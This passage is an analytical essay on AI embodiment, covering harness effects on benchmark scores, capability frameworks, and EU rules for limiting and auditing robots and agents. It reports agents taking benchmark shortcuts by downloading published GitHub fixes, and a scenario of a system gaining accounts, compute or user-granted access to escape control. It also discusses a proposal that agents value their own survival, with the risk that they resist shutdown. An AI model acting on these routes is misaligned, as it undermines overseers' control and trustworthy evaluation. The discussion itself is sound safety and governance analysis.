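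Copies in training are closer to being one mind. With DiLoCo, they learn separately for a while, then average their changes and all continue from the same weights, so each keeps some of what the others learned. Goertzel wanted a community with more unity than people have, and these copies would have it. But averaging is cruder than the search for useful features that he had in mind, because it includes the bad changes along with the good.

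### The same mistake in every copy

Copies that share their knowledge also share their blind spots. If a fleet's vision model can't recognise glass doors, twelve robots that use it will all drive into the same door, and none can warn the others beforehand. In a group of twelve people, somebody would probably notice the handle.

Voting helps much less when errors are shared. If three systems are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If the three are instead copies that all get the same 8% of cases wrong and make their remaining errors independently, the majority is wrong 8.1% of the time, even though each copy is still wrong only 10% of the time. Even with a thousand copies, the majority's error rate wouldn't fall below 8%.

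The same thing happens when copies estimate a quantity, such as the distance to a shelf. If n estimates are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A thousand copies are worth a thousand independent ones if the correlation between them is zero, but only about two if it is 0.5.

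Tran and Kiela tested a team in which several agents answered separately and a judge chose the best answer. They increased the randomness of the answers to make them more varied. With a budget of 500 thinking tokens, the team averaged 31.0% and a single agent averaged 39.0%. Each team member had only part of the budget, so weaker individual reasoning may explain the result better than shared errors do.

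Kim and colleagues report that isolated agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator. These figures are estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures, not of how often agents failed. Across all tasks, isolated agents succeeded 37.0% of the time and single agents 46.6%, so isolated agents failed about 1.2 times as often. The program that joined the isolated agents' results didn't compare them or take a vote, so it couldn't correct errors.

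An orchestrator can catch an error that one agent makes by chance, but if it runs on the same weights as the other agents, it may miss an error they all share. Averaging weights spreads a correction to every copy as soon as one learns it, but it also makes the copies more alike, which removes the variety that Goertzel wanted from a community of minds. For the robots that can't see glass, an ultrasonic sensor might help more than another thousand copies of the same vision model.

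## How much of a system's ability lies in its tools and surroundings?

An ultrasonic sensor would let the robots detect glass doors without any improvement in their vision model. Someone who examined only the model's weights couldn't explain why the robots had stopped driving into the glass.

The same difficulty arises with any mind that is body-centred in Goertzel's sense, because most of its patterns run between its body and its surroundings. An accountant with a spreadsheet, thirty years of files and a colleague next door can answer questions she couldn't answer in an empty room, and a scan of her brain wouldn't reveal what is in the files. Studying a language model's weights and ignoring its harness is the equivalent mistake. Philosophers disagree about whether the files are part of the accountant's mind, but with a language model we can at least change the harness and measure the effect.

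### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers argue that a mind can include things outside the body. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape in the imagination takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Rotating it on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose and press the button, and players often do this to find out whether the shape will fit. If a brain implant rotated the shape equally fast, Clark and Chalmers think we would clearly count its work as thinking. They see no good reason to treat the button differently because it is outside the head.

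In their main example, Clark and Chalmers compare two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street too. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was there even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled the address. They also imagine a twin of Otto who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. The twin walks to the wrong street, although nothing inside his head differs from Otto's.

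Clark and Chalmers argue that whether a tool counts as part of its user's mind depends on whether it is reliably there when the user needs it. They consider the objection that real thinking is only what a mind can do anywhere, so a notebook is an optional extra because it is easy to take away. They accept that the portable part of the mind is worth studying by itself. But if people could plug extra short-term memory into their brains, they reply, it would take part in their thinking for as long as it was plugged in. A brain isn't always available either, since people sleep and get drunk.

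This reply answers the complaint about portability but not the general objection, because a carpenter's hammer may always hang from his belt and still be only something he uses. Clark and Chalmers therefore also need their claim that the notebook does the same job as memory. Critics can reject that claim, for example by arguing that marks on paper mean something only because people read them, whereas brain states need no reader.

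Clark and Chalmers count only some tools as part of the mind. In their example, Otto consults his notebook whenever it is relevant, gets the information easily and trusts it automatically. He also wrote each entry because he accepted it at the time, though they are less sure that this last condition is necessary. They think the internet would fail several of these conditions for most people. By the same conditions, a file of notes that a language model writes for itself, and that its harness loads at the start of every session, is a better candidate than a web search. The model may not search at all, and it shouldn't automatically trust what it finds.

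This disagreement hardly matters for predicting behaviour, because anyone who wants to know where Otto will go has to read his notebook, whether it is part of his mind or a tool.

### Telling a tool from a body part

Goertzel approaches the boundary from the side of the body. His three rough marks of a body part give these results for two prosthetic arms, a walking stick and a search tool:

| | Always kept? | Grown from other parts? | Used to sense and to act? |
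|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prosthetic arm | Mostly | No | Acts, but senses little |
| Prosthetic arm with good sensors | Mostly | No | Yes |
| Walking stick | No | No | Yes |
| Language model's search tool | Only if every session includes it | No | Senses, but hardly acts |

A search tool sends out a query and brings back text, but the query changes almost nothing on the web. A browser that can also fill in forms would do better on the third test. Whoever sets up the harness decides how permanent either tool is, and can include it in one session and leave it out of the next.

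A mind can develop around a tool, even though a manufactured tool doesn't grow out of a body. Clark and Chalmers suggest that children's brains develop in ways that rely on the devices they learn with. Something similar happens to language models. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite a finding that models with extra training on records from one harness score up to 29 percentage points lower when they move to another. Models without that training vary far less. A model that depends heavily on one harness is closer to Goertzel's idea of embodiment than one that works equally well in any.

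The walking stick passes the third test surprisingly well. Inserm's *Tools* describes a 2018 experiment by the neuroscientist Luke Miller and his colleagues at Inserm, the French institute for medical research. Volunteers held a wooden rod that they couldn't see while the researchers tapped it in different places. The volunteers located the taps as accurately as taps on their own arms.

The rod has no nerves, so the information had to reach the hand as vibration. The team recorded the vibrations and found that they changed predictably with where the rod was tapped. It then fed the recordings into a computer simulation of the skin's touch receptors, and could also locate the tap very precisely from the simulated responses. Taps on a part of the rod that was only foam produced unfamiliar vibrations that gave the volunteers no useful information about location.

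Later work suggests that the brain reuses its methods for locating touch on the body to locate touch on a tool. *Somatosensory Cortex Efficiently Processes Touch Located Beyond the Body* reports that the brain processes touches on the rod and on the arm in similar stages. *A Somatosensory Computation That Unifies Limbs and Tools* proposes that people locate a touch by combining estimates of its distance from known points, which on a rod are the handle and the tip. For example, if a touch on an 80 cm rod feels 30 cm from the handle and 50 cm from the tip, both estimates give the same location.

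Inserm concludes that the brain treats a held tool as a sensory organ in its own right. As *Precise tactile localization on tools in two dimensions* points out, most of the evidence comes from taps along the length of a rod held in line with the arm. Even so, the volunteers could sense through an object they had only just picked up and would soon put down, so this mark of a body part doesn't depend on the other two.

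### One model and two scores

ARC-AGI-3 tests AI systems on unfamiliar turn-based games without explaining the rules or the goal. A system has to discover both by trying things. People can solve all the games, and a system's score depends on how efficiently it uses its actions compared with them.

In September 2026, ARC Prize published two sets of results for GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 test on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses used. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations so the model can continue from its earlier work.

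| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The best-known figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the top scores in each harness and come from different effort settings. When both harnesses are run at maximum effort, the gap is about 36 points. The better result also cost less, $17,332 compared with $26,098.

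OpenAI's post *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done badly. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra found an even larger difference.

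ARC Prize says the Standard harness already provides all the information that a model needs to solve each game. Astra therefore needed only a better memory of its own thinking, not a better view of the games. With the Standard harness, it relied on notes, rather like Otto. The notes were precise, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", but Astra lost whatever it didn't write down. The scores are a reason not to assume that a notebook works as well as memory.

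How much of Astra's ability lies in the harness also depends on how much reasoning effort it uses. The difference between harnesses is 80.5 points at low effort and less than half that at maximum. Extra reasoning helped a great deal when the harness repeatedly discarded Astra's earlier reasoning, but made little difference when Astra could build on it.

Comparisons between models can mislead if the harness changes too. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including one by TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's came from a different one. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still far above Sol. Strands Agents, which makes harness software, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 in its own harness, compared with a published 30.16%. That is a vendor's own result,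 and the two scores may come from different sets of games.

### Coding with one tool or many

ARC Prize also let Astra write and run code in a third harness, called PRO-LONG. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. It checked the programs' predictions against what happened in the game. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

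A coding agent without tools can't open a file, so researchers usually compare agents that have a few tools with agents that have many. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 completed 45.9% of the software tasks in SWE-bench Pro with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness.

Some of these differences may be due to chance, since a model often solves different tasks when it repeats a test. Liu and Han therefore ran seven models in three harnesses and also repeated runs without changing anything. The simplest harness, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line. Claude Code and OpenCode add special tools for reading, searching and editing files, and summarise the history when it grows long.

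On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the result of 13% of tasks in the typical comparison, the same share as rerunning one harness. On a larger set of about 400 tasks, four models averaged 0.2 points more in Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.9 to 1.2. Some differences were larger. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in Claude Code or mini-SWE-agent, which Liu and Han link to OpenCode not continuing replies that hit the length limit. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks.

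*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reached a similar result with three models, three harnesses and 642 tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, differences between models 2.7%, and differences between harnesses 0.3%. The harness had more effect on token use. One model, Kimi K3, used twice as many tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent as in another harness, Pi.

These studies compare harnesses that all work, and even a command line is enough to read, search and edit files, so the 0.3% figure doesn't measure the harness's whole contribution to an agent's ability. Connecting a harness badly can lower its score far more. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a full one.

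A single extra tool can also change what a test measures. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published repair from GitHub, a code-sharing site, in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han then cut the agents off from the internet, because with it they only needed to find a repair that someone else had written.

### What a system could do, can do now and can get to

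Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, a 2023 paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, provide terms for these differences. They use "affordances" for the resources and opportunities that let a system influence the world, such as internet access or a robot arm. They then distinguish three sets of abilities:

- Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do with any imaginable set of affordances.
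- Contextual capabilities are what it can do right now, with the affordances it has.
- Reachable capabilities include those, plus whatever it could do with further affordances that it can obtain from its present situation.

One of their examples is a model that can't add two six-digit numbers by itself but knows how to use a calculator. Addition is among its absolute capabilities throughout, because there are affordances with which it would succeed. The other two depend on its situation:

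| Situation | Contextual: can it add now? | Reachable: can it get to the point of adding? |
|---|---|---|
| Stored on a disk and not running | No | No |
| Running without tools | No | Only if it can get someone to give it a tool |
| Running with a web browser | Not yet | Yes, by opening an online calculator |
| Running with the calculator open | Yes | Yes |

The weights are identical in all four rows. An evaluator who tested the model without tools would correctly report that it couldn't add, but that report would be a poor guide to its abilities once someone connected a browser. The agents that downloaded repairs from GitHub similarly used one affordance to get what they needed for the task.

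*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) applies the framework to email and cloud accounts. A system that can create accounts and manage their passwords could give itself more computing resources or wider permissions. Sometimes a system needs a person's decision to gain more access, and the playbook also considers future systems that might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it.

Absolute capabilities are the hardest of the three to establish. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a test can show that a system has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. If ARC Prize had used only the Standard harness, readers could easily have mistaken 62.7% for the limit of what Astra's weights allow. The definition is also very broad. If the imaginable affordances include a button that starts a finished calculator program, any system that can press a button has the absolute capability to do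 long division. The definition needs to limit how much of the work an affordance may do, or the term will describe the tools more than the system.

The framework counts the prompts and stored documents in a harness as part of the system, because they change how it responds, and counts tools as affordances. Astra's retained reasoning fits better as part of the system, while the environment where it could run code is an affordance. Drawing the line elsewhere would produce a different list of absolute capabilities for the same weights.

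### Whether stronger models need less help

If each generation of models needs less help from its harness, studying the weights alone should become a smaller mistake over time. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected coding scores that fit this idea. GPT-4o scored between 23.2% and 38.8% depending on the harness, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 varied less, scoring between 73.2% and 77.6%. The comparison is only suggestive, because the figures come from different sources and the second range combines two models.

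*Harness-Bench* (2026) gives better evidence. Yao, Tan and colleagues ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks, such as cleaning sales data and updating business records, and gave partial credit for unfinished work. Models with higher average scores had scores that varied less between harnesses, with a correlation of −0.76. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores ranged from 66.5 to 73.1, while Qwen3.8-27B's ranged from 25.9 to 65.1. Without Qwen, the correlation was still −0.67.

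The pattern was weaker for the rate at which models completed tasks in full. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate varied by 9.1 percentage points between harnesses, and GLM-5.3's by 13.5. A strong model apparently gets most of a task done in any reasonable harness, but whether it finishes the rest still depends on the harness. Each model and harness pair attempted each task only once, so chance explains some of the variation.

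Easy tests also make strong models look independent of their harnesses. Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 93% and 95% in all three of Liu and Han's harnesses on the larger set of tasks, which left little room for differences. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) found that harnesses mattered much more on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Claude beat GPT in one harness but lost in the other three, by up to 30 points. Astra is among the strongest models available, but its score on ARC-AGI-3 still depended heavily on its harness.

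Whether a model can work without its harness depends on what the harness was doing for it. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) grades tests by how many important decisions the harness makes. At one extreme, the harness does every critical step and the model only fills in templates, so weak and strong models score the same. At the other, the model has to handle errors, produce the final records and submit them itself, so scores differ between models. A better model can make more of these decisions itself, and developers can then remove them from the harness.

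But the harness has to keep the memory of the current task, however good the model is. A model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so they can't record what happened three moves ago in a game it has never seen. Better weights also can't replace a missing file tool or ultrasonic sensor.

A stronger model may get more from the same tool. Given a place to run code, Astra built small software libraries for individual games, whereas a model that can't program would have no use for it.

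## How does the kind of embodiment change how a system can be limited and held to account?

The ways to limit a system depend on how it is embodied, because every limit has to act on something, such as a body, a radio link, a file of weights or a password. A developer can limit GPT-6 Astra by taking away the place where it runs code, without changing its weights, but a robot arm that swings too fast needs a slower motor or a fence. Accountability also depends on embodiment, because an investigator has to find out which part of a system caused the harm and who was responsible for that part.

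### Fences and stop buttons for one body

A robot with one body is the easiest system to limit because it acts from one place. An engineer can fence it in, cap its speed or fit a stop button without understanding its software.

The EU's Machinery Regulation relies heavily on limits of this kind. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), a paper by Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy. Some documents give the original date of 14 January, which the EU later corrected, as a table by the consultancy IBF Solutions shows. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) explains that the Regulation covers powered assemblies with at least one moving part. This includes most robots, although the Regulation doesn't use the word "robot". It exempts weapons, certain vehicles and some other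 machines.

The adopted text (Council of the EU, 2023) has special rules for mobile machines that work without constant human control. Such a machine must stay in an enclosed zone with protective barriers or devices, detect people, domestic animals and obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment calls for it. Mahler suggests that a hospital supply robot could stay in the pharmacy and laboratory wings, where trained staff work, while a robot in the public corridors would need to detect patients and visitors.

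We can estimate how far ahead a robot has to detect someone. If it moves at speed v, takes time t to react and then brakes at a constant rate a, it stops after a distance of:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, with half a second to react and braking of 3 metres per second squared, travels 1.1 metres before it stops. Stopping takes one second, during which a person walking towards the robot at the same speed covers another 1.5 metres. The robot therefore has to detect the person at least 2.6 metres away to stop before they collide.

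Where relevant, these machines must also let a human supervisor watch them remotely. The supervisor must be able to see the machine and its working area, directly or indirectly, but can only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The machine must not be able to operate when this supervisory function is inactive.

Some bodies are dangerous to stop. A wheeled robot on a level floor can usually cut its power, but a humanoid that does so on a staircase will fall on anyone below. It needs working motors, sensors and balancing software to reach a safe state, and any of these may have failed. A tall robot may also frighten people without touching them. Mahler points out that the required risk assessment covers psychological stress as well as physical injury.

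A fence limits where a robot can go, but the robot's effects can reach further. A robot that packs the wrong medicine inside a locked cell can harm a patient in another city. The Regulation partly addresses this by requiring machines with "self-evolving" behaviour to stay within a task and movement space that the manufacturer defined in advance. But Mahler notes that users often choose a robot's tasks and working area, and that a software update or a new arm can change what it is able to do. A hospital might, for example, use a robot to lift patients when the manufacturer assessed it for carrying towels.

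### Stopping a fleet

A system with more than one body needs limits on each body and on the link between them. If two robots are carrying a table and a supervisor stops only one, the other may pull the table over. The Regulation's rules for remote control mostly concern one machine at a time. Each control unit must clearly identify the machine it controls and affect only that machine, and the machine must respond only to signals from the intended units. These rules prevent a command for one robot from moving another, but they don't ensure that a stop command reaches every robot in a joint task.

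Cutting the link has opposite effects in different kinds of fleet. If a central program sends every command, cutting the link stops the robots, as long as their designers planned for this. The Regulation requires remote-controlled machines to stop automatically when no validation signal arrives within a set time. If each robot runs its own copy of a model, however, all twelve keep working but can no longer receive a warning or an order to stop.

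Human supervision also becomes harder as a fleet grows. Suppose each robot needs two minutes of help twice an hour. Twelve robots would keep one supervisor busy for 48 minutes of every hour, and fifteen would take up the full hour. Waits stay short only if the requests are spread out. Robots with the same vision model tend to make the same mistakes, so sunlight on a wet floor could make all twelve ask for help at once, and the last would wait 22 minutes. Mahler notes that the Regulation doesn't specify how to staff supervision.

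### When the system can change bodies

If a flexibly embodied system loses one robot, it can use another. A limit therefore has to apply to something the system needs in every body, such as its weights, its computing power or its credentials (the passwords and digital keys that robots and online services check before they accept a command).

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can correct or withdraw them for every robot at once. It loses that control when it lets other people download them, because nobody can be sure of recalling every copy. The robot-arm policy OmniAct has 400 million parameters, which take up 800 megabytes at 16 bits each. A 1-gigabit-per-second connection can copy that in 6.4 seconds.

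Limits on computing power work best for models that need a data centre, because the operator can switch off the machines. They do little to limit a model the size of OmniAct, which would fit in the memory of an ordinary phone. Google DeepMind's On-Device model runs on the robot's own computer. Such models keep working when the network fails, which makes them useful but also means that nobody can stop them by switching off a server.

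Credentials suit exchangeable bodies better, because the owner can cancel a key and every robot that checks it will then reject commands sent with that key. The Regulation's requirement that machines respond only to intended control units is a limit of this kind. Such a limit fails if several systems share a key, since cancelling the key also stops the systems that work properly. A robot that checks which keys are valid only once a day could obey a cancelled key for up to 24 hours. One that checks every second would stop almost immediately, but would also stop whenever the network failed.

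### Limiting words and tools

A mind without a body affects the world only through what it communicates, so any limit has to apply to the channel between the mind and other people. For Goertzel's theorem-prover, the limit can be very strict. If the system may send only formal proofs, a simple program can check every step and reject anything that isn't a valid proof.

A chatbot communicates in ordinary language, and programs can't check advice as reliably as they can check proofs. The company that runs the chatbot can block certain topics or users, but a filter can't tell from the text what the reader will do with it. A question about how much of a medicine is dangerous may come from a worried parent or from someone who plans to poison a relative.

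Words are also hard to take back. A supervisor can stop a robot halfway through a movement, but if a chatbot wrongly tells a technician that a saw is safe without its guard, the technician may remove the guard before anyone corrects the mistake. The Regulation covers the saw, but the chatbot isn't machinery because it has no moving parts.

The natural way to limit a body-centred system that depends on tools is to restrict its tools and access. An owner might let an agent read email but not send it, or spend up to £50 without asking. This is often the most practical kind of limit because the owner doesn't need to understand or change the weights. It fails when the remaining tools can do the same job. For example, an agent that can't send email may still be able to send a message through a website's contact form.

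Tools that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. An agent that can read private files and publish web pages could publish the private files. Ten tools form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. The owner has to consider these combinations and any further access each tool could provide, which is why Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a system's reachable capabilities from what it can do now.

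The person who chooses the tools may not work for the company that made the model. Hansen and Xu explain that developers can connect Gemini Robotics ER 2 to Google Search or to any function they define. Google DeepMind can test the model, but not with every combination of tools that its customers will build.

### One faulty model in three arrangements

Suppose a vision model sometimes fails to recognise a kneeling person. Each robot that uses it works ten hours a day, and the fault causes one dangerous event per 10,000 hours of work. After the first event, it takes three days to find the cause and withdraw the model.

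| Arrangement | Robots | Average time between events | Further events expected in three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robot | 1 | 1,000 days | 0.003 |
| A fleet | 12 | 83 days | 0.04 |
| A service that any robot can call | 5,000 | 0.2 days | 15 |

An hour beside any of these robots is equally dangerous. The fault appears on the first day in the service, but might not appear for nearly three years in a single robot. Once it is found, one correction can protect everyone. But the service also causes far more dangerous events during the same three-day delay.

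The service has this advantage only if someone collects the reports. If 500 firms own ten robots each, an average firm sees one event every 100 days. In ten days, the firms would see about 50 events in total, but only two or three firms would see more than one. A firm that saw only one might reasonably blame poor lighting or a careless worker. The provider receives the robots' camera images but may never hear that someone had to jump out of the way.

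A gradual release would reduce the harm. If the provider first gave a new version to 50 robots, the fault would cause one event every 20 days on average, and only 0.15 further events would be expected during the three-day delay. But a 20-day trial would have only a 63% chance of revealing the fault, and a 95% chance would require 60 days. Holding the version back that long could also delay the correction of an older fault in the other robots.

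The three arrangements also differ in who can stop the model and what else stops with it. The owner of a single robot can press a button. The fleet's operator can stop all twelve, but this halts the warehouse. The provider can withdraw the service from 5,000 robots at once, but some will be carrying loads or standing on stairs. Each robot therefore needs its own way to reach a safe state. The Regulation requires the control systems of autonomous mobile machines to perform safety functions by themselves, even when a remote supervisor gives the orders.

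### How European law treats AI in machines

The service in this example would raise questions about AI as well as machinery. The EU had planned to apply its AI Act alongside the Machinery Regulation, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed this to avoid overlapping rules. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The European Commission must now add the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to the machinery rules, and the additions must apply by 2 August 2028.

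The requirements include risk management, human oversight, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. Better reporting could help a provider discover that 50 events at different firms have one cause. Until the Commission acts, the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements will apply from January 2027, and manufacturers may show that they meet them by using standards written for the AI Act. EUROGIP notes that harmonised standards for AI under the Machinery Regulation don't exist yet, and that the effect of the change will depend on what the Commission writes.

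According to the Department for the Economy, AI in a machine is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, the AI must serve a safety function or be able to endanger health and safety if it fails. Second, the machine must belong to a category that already requires assessment by an independent body, even if the manufacturer can avoid the assessment by following harmonised standards. A camera system that detects people would meet the first condition, but software that only makes a robot sort parcels faster would not. The UK government expects relatively few machines to meet both conditions at present.

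General-purpose robot models are harder to classify. A planner that decides which room to clean next can endanger someone if it sends the robot through a crowded doorway, even though it seems to be a convenience. A separate scanner that stops the robot near people would reduce that danger, so the same planner could be a safety risk in one robot and a minor feature in another.

The meaning of "self-evolving" is also uncertain. Mahler reports that the Regulation requires independent assessment of safety systems with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. He treats self-evolving behaviour largely as self-learning, which would seem to exclude a model whose weights stay fixed during use. *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, from the testing company Intertek, interprets the term more broadly, so that a fixed model may count if its training lets it respond flexibly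 to new inputs. Intertek's interpretation isn't law. Many robot models have fixed weights, so the narrower reading could exempt them from this requirement.

### Google DeepMind's own safety results

Google DeepMind has tested whether a general-purpose planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, can help keep people safe. Hansen and Xu call it the company's safest model and report that it outperformed its predecessor, ER 1.6, and other leading models on tests of following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. The planner also stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and resumed work only once the area was clear.

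These are the developer's own results, and Hansen and Xu don't say how many times the humanoid faced this situation or how often it failed to stop. Those numbers matter because even if a robot stops in all of n independent trials, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After a hundred successes, the failure rate could still be about 3%, and ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. Even then, trials with standing people wouldn't reveal a fault that affects only kneeling people.

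The company has also introduced a benchmark for planners that direct other models. It tests whether a planner enforces safety rules, monitors its surroundings, recognises physically impossible tasks and asks people for clarification. The last two abilities are useful when a planner has no advance information about which body it will have, because an instruction to lift a 20 kg box may be reasonable for one robot and dangerous for another.

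### Finding the part that failed

When a robot with a language model drops a glass, the cause may be the gripper, the weights or a bad match between them. An investigator can try the model on a second robot of the same type, then try a different model on the first robot:

| Cause | Same model on the second robot | Different model on the first robot |
|---|---|---|
| Worn gripper | Works | Fails |
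| Faulty weights | Fails | Works |
| Bad match between model and robot | Works | Works |

Accountability is hardest in the last case. Suppose the model learned to work with a stiff controller and this robot has a soft one. The model's developer can show that the model works on other robots, and the robot's maker can show that the robot works with other models. Whoever connected the two parts is then probably responsible, unless one supplier failed to mention what its part required. The investigator also has to use the same harness throughout.

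To reproduce a robot's accident, an investigator needs to know exactly what was running. If the robot can run different models, its serial number identifies the body but not the model, just as a number plate identifies a car but not its driver. An identifier for an AI agent could record the version of the weights, the instance, the tools and settings in its harness, and the company operating it. The robot's records could then link each action to a body and an identifier. Online services could ask for the same identifier before accepting a payment or a booking.

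Such identifiers would help only if they were hard to forge and someone kept the register up to date. They could also harm privacy, because websites could use a permanent number to track everything a person's agent did. A temporary number that only the operator could link to a customer would reduce this problem, but investigators would then depend on the operator's cooperation.

Mahler explains that the Regulation already requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to record data about their safety-related decisions, and that the data must be available for a year. The law doesn't require them to record everything. If one of the warehouse robots stored its full 1 gigabit per second, ten hours of work would produce 4.5 terabytes, and a year of daily use would produce over 1,600 terabytes. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand what an investigator will need.

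The Regulation provides for these records so that manufacturers can prove to an authority that a machine complies. Mahler warns that people who need them for other purposes, such as a claim for damages, may have trouble getting them. When a remote service sends a robot commands, the robot's own record might contain only those commands, while the reasons for them are on the provider's computers.

Users usually see only a robot's body and the character that speaks through it, and neither reliably indicates what failed. If a robot breaks a glass and its character apologises through a second robot, a user may distrust the second robot too. That is sensible if the model's weights caused the accident, but not if the first robot had a worn gripper. An experiment could separate trust in the body from trust in the character. After an accident, some participants would meet the same character in a new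 robot, and others would meet a new character in the same robot. The experimenters could then ask participants whom or what they blamed and whether they would hand the robot another glass.

The characters that robots present can also mislead users about how much the robots have in common. Three robots with different names and voices may seem to give independent opinions even though they all run the same weights. If three robots share one character but have separate memories, a user may assume that what they tell one robot is available to the others. For example, a patient might tell one hospital robot about an allergy and assume that the robot serving lunch has that information. Giving robots with separate memories different names would make that mistake less likely.

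Finding the cause doesn't settle who should answer for it. Mahler points out that the Machinery Regulation places duties on people, unlike the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws, which robots had to obey. In 2017 the European Parliament argued that robots become harder to regard as mere tools as they gain autonomy, and that this raises questions about liability. But a court can confine a person because a person has only one body. Punishing a machine that can change bodies would make little sense, because it could continue its work in another robot. Penalties for developers, operators and owners don't have this problem.

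### Does a body make a system care?

People's behaviour depends on what they care about as well as on limits and penalties. Goertzel blamed much human self-centredness on having a single body, but he didn't explain the mechanism in detail. It may be that a mind with a single body has a strong reason to put its own safety first, because it loses everything when that body is destroyed. A mind that can move to another robot has less reason to do so.

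However, having less to lose could also make a system careless. A driver who won't have to pay for repairs may treat a hire car worse than her own. A system with a hundred spare robots might similarly risk damaging its bodies, even when doing so endangers people nearby. Goertzel's conjecture therefore depends on the system having some reason to care about other people once it cares less about its own body.

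In *A Call for Embodied AI*, Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) argue that language models make false statements, and are hard to make act on human values, because they don't care about truth. They think a vulnerable body could give an AI agent a reason to care. They want agents to "prioritize their continued existence and our bindings to them". Such an agent would learn to value truth because mistakes could threaten its survival or its ties to people. Birhane and McGann's argument about precariousness starts from the same idea.

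Survival gives an agent a reason to have accurate beliefs, but not necessarily to be honest. A moth needs to know where birds are, but it also survives by looking like bark to them. The argument that the agent will be honest therefore depends mostly on its ties to people. Those ties could be affection or simple dependence, and a dependent agent might try to make people depend on it in return.

Paolo and colleagues consider the systems that choose what people see on social media to be closer to embodiment than language models are, because these systems learn from constant interaction with users and have goals tied to their own survival. They write that such a system is, at best, like a considerate friend, but acknowledge that it can also encourage addiction and that its close involvement in people's lives brings greater risks. A system whose survival depends on holding people's attention learns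 how to do so whether or not it is good for them.

Paolo and colleagues also argue that embodied agents will be easier to align with human values, because adjusting an agent's goals is simpler than editing huge amounts of training data. They compare this to raising children or training pets. But "keep people watching" was an easy goal to specify, and the trouble came from what the systems learned to do to achieve it. Paolo and colleagues accept that embodied agents would still need oversight. An agent that valued its own existence might need more, since it would have a reason to avoid being switched off.

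Neither side has shown that the kind of body produces the expected motives. Goertzel planned experiments but reported none, and *A Call for Embodied AI* argues for a position without testing whether vulnerable agents care more. It cites Held and Hein's experiment with kittens, but that experiment concerned vision. The simulated agents that Kadambi and colleagues discuss are more relevant. They helped each other only when their internal states were linked, which suggests that a vulnerable body isn't enough and that one agent's condition has to affect another's. This fits Paolo and colleagues' emphasis on ties to others and Goertzel's proposal to connect minds directly, but it doesn't support Goertzel's claim about exchanging bodies.

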